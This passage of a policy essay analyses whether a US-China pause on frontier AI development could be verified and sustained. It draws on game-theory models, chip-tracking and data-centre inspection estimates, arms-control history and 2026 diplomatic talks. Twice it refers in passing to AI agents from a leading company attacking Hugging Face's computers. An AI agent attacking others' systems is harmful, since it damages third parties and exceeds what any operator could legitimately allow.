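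The players also don't suffer equal damage. A company can lose no more than it is worth, and the public bears the rest. Its directors might correctly calculate that d is 0.25 for the company when it is 3 for everyone. Better information would not change their decision, which is a strong reason for binding rules even where companies understand the risk. A government counts more of the harm because its own citizens are among the victims, but it may ignore harm to other countries.

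The competitors also start from unequal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading country and one that is behind, each choosing whether to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, the pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. In some cases, which cannot arise in Conitzer's symmetrical game, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

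Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but they concede that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited. They expect those conditions to improve as more people fear losing control of AI.

The weakest assumption is that d is known. Conitzer himself says that people do not understand the risks of RSI. Two governments with different estimates of d could believe they were playing different games, and the more optimistic one would start RSI.

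### What inspectors could see

Whatever incentives the countries face, an agreement needs a way to check that both sides are keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. Inspectors could watch declared chips at a known site and cut the power if necessary. New chips come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them.

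Hidden chips are a much harder problem. The table shows what a data centre looks like from outside and gives its size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

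Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that the largest sites also need transmission lines, which are visible from space.

Sales records can also help investigators trace AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still miss around a million. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

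If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause training, in a month. A container with 100 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in less than ten months. Neither group of chips could match the largest training runs of 2026, so inspection could still prevent a secret project as large as those runs. But whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train, fewer chips are needed to match them.

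### Why research is easier to hide than training

Finding those more efficient methods takes far fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) of MIRI cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

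However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a bigger computer to test them. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but could not use it on any large computer that inspectors knew about.

For now, a secret project would also need skilled researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and some of them might report it, especially for money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. Progress would continue, but much more slowly.

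Automated research would remove this protection. A secret project with a capable enough model would need only chips, not human researchers who might talk to journalists. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify before AI can do most of the research than afterwards.

Rules about how a company may use a model are even harder to check. A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not whether its models are answering customers or designing a successor. To verify an international version of Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would need access to the companies' code and to records of what their models were doing. Scher suggests having AI screen these and pass on only possible violations to inspectors, to protect trade secrets. He also proposes full-time auditors, like the inspectors American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. American companies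 have begun to accept embedded evaluators, but they would find Chinese government inspectors much harder to accept.

### What arms control shows

Hostile governments have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other station inspectors permanently outside one of its missile plants. But finding a violation did not make Russia comply. The United States accused it in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied this, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

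In a June essay quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic mentions the INF Treaty as a precedent but warns that such arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". The council considers the history of arms control an inadequate model for AI. One reason to agree is that inspectors can count missiles, and a destroyed missile stays destroyed, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them. Another is that chips have many legitimate uses, so a treaty could not simply abolish them.

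The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China would sign limits and then cheat, while American law would force companies in the United States to comply. This is a good objection to a treaty based on promises, but it is less persuasive against one with strong inspections, except where violations are too small for inspectors to find.

The right to inspect may also achieve little if governments are reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, and the host country cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection.

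### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines whether a pause would remain worth keeping. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and restarts its own programme. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating does not pay when

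1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This holds when q is at least about 32%. Inspectors could therefore deter a rational government while missing two-thirds of violations. But a government could misjudge its chances and cheat anyway.

Catching a cheat in time gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that countries keep adding chips, which would let a cheat progress faster. In his example, a country that starts six months behind the paused leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep up, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months.

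The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. But the underlying problem is real, and it suggests that a long pause should limit the growth of chip stockpiles as well as training.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have taken only preliminary steps. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each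 side would share.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

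If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning through an incident channel might keep a government from thinking the attack was deliberate. The channel would also give each side some evidence about d. But none of these steps limits training or RSI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying future limits, which seems sensible because such methods will take time to develop.

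Trump opposes global control of AI, but he said after the summit that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

The competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

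### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

The most common objection to a slowdown is that careful developers would obey it and careless ones would overtake them. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". How soon China would gain that advantage depends on how far ahead American companies are. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. In an essay on AI in 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls.

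A six-month lead might allow a pause of more than six months. A country that is behind can learn from the leader's methods, but only until it catches up. In Gan's model, such learning accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, which is why the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But Gan derived the 81% from the assumed lead and catch-up time, so it is not independent evidence that the leader can safely wait.

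His simulations also give the objection some support. When the follower kept racing, a rule that delayed the use of new models in research lowered the leader's risk of catastrophe but raised the risk for the world. The delay came mostly near the end, when systems were very capable and the follower could catch up. Amodei's waiting period would have a similar weakness, because its delays also grow as the jumps between models get larger.

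Being first is worth little, though, if the winner cannot control what it has built. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, a player that starts alone loses 0.5, although the other player loses more. The objection also assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American company. Nor does the objection apply to competition within the United States, where a law could slow every company at once.

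Amodei would cooperate with China on safety and keep the export controls. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's research gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, so the controls would make a pause safer for the United States. But the controls could also make China less willing to join, if its leaders saw the agreement as a way to keep them in second place. A delay of a few months may be possible without China. The pause of many years that Lifland wants would need an agreement that neither government has proposed.
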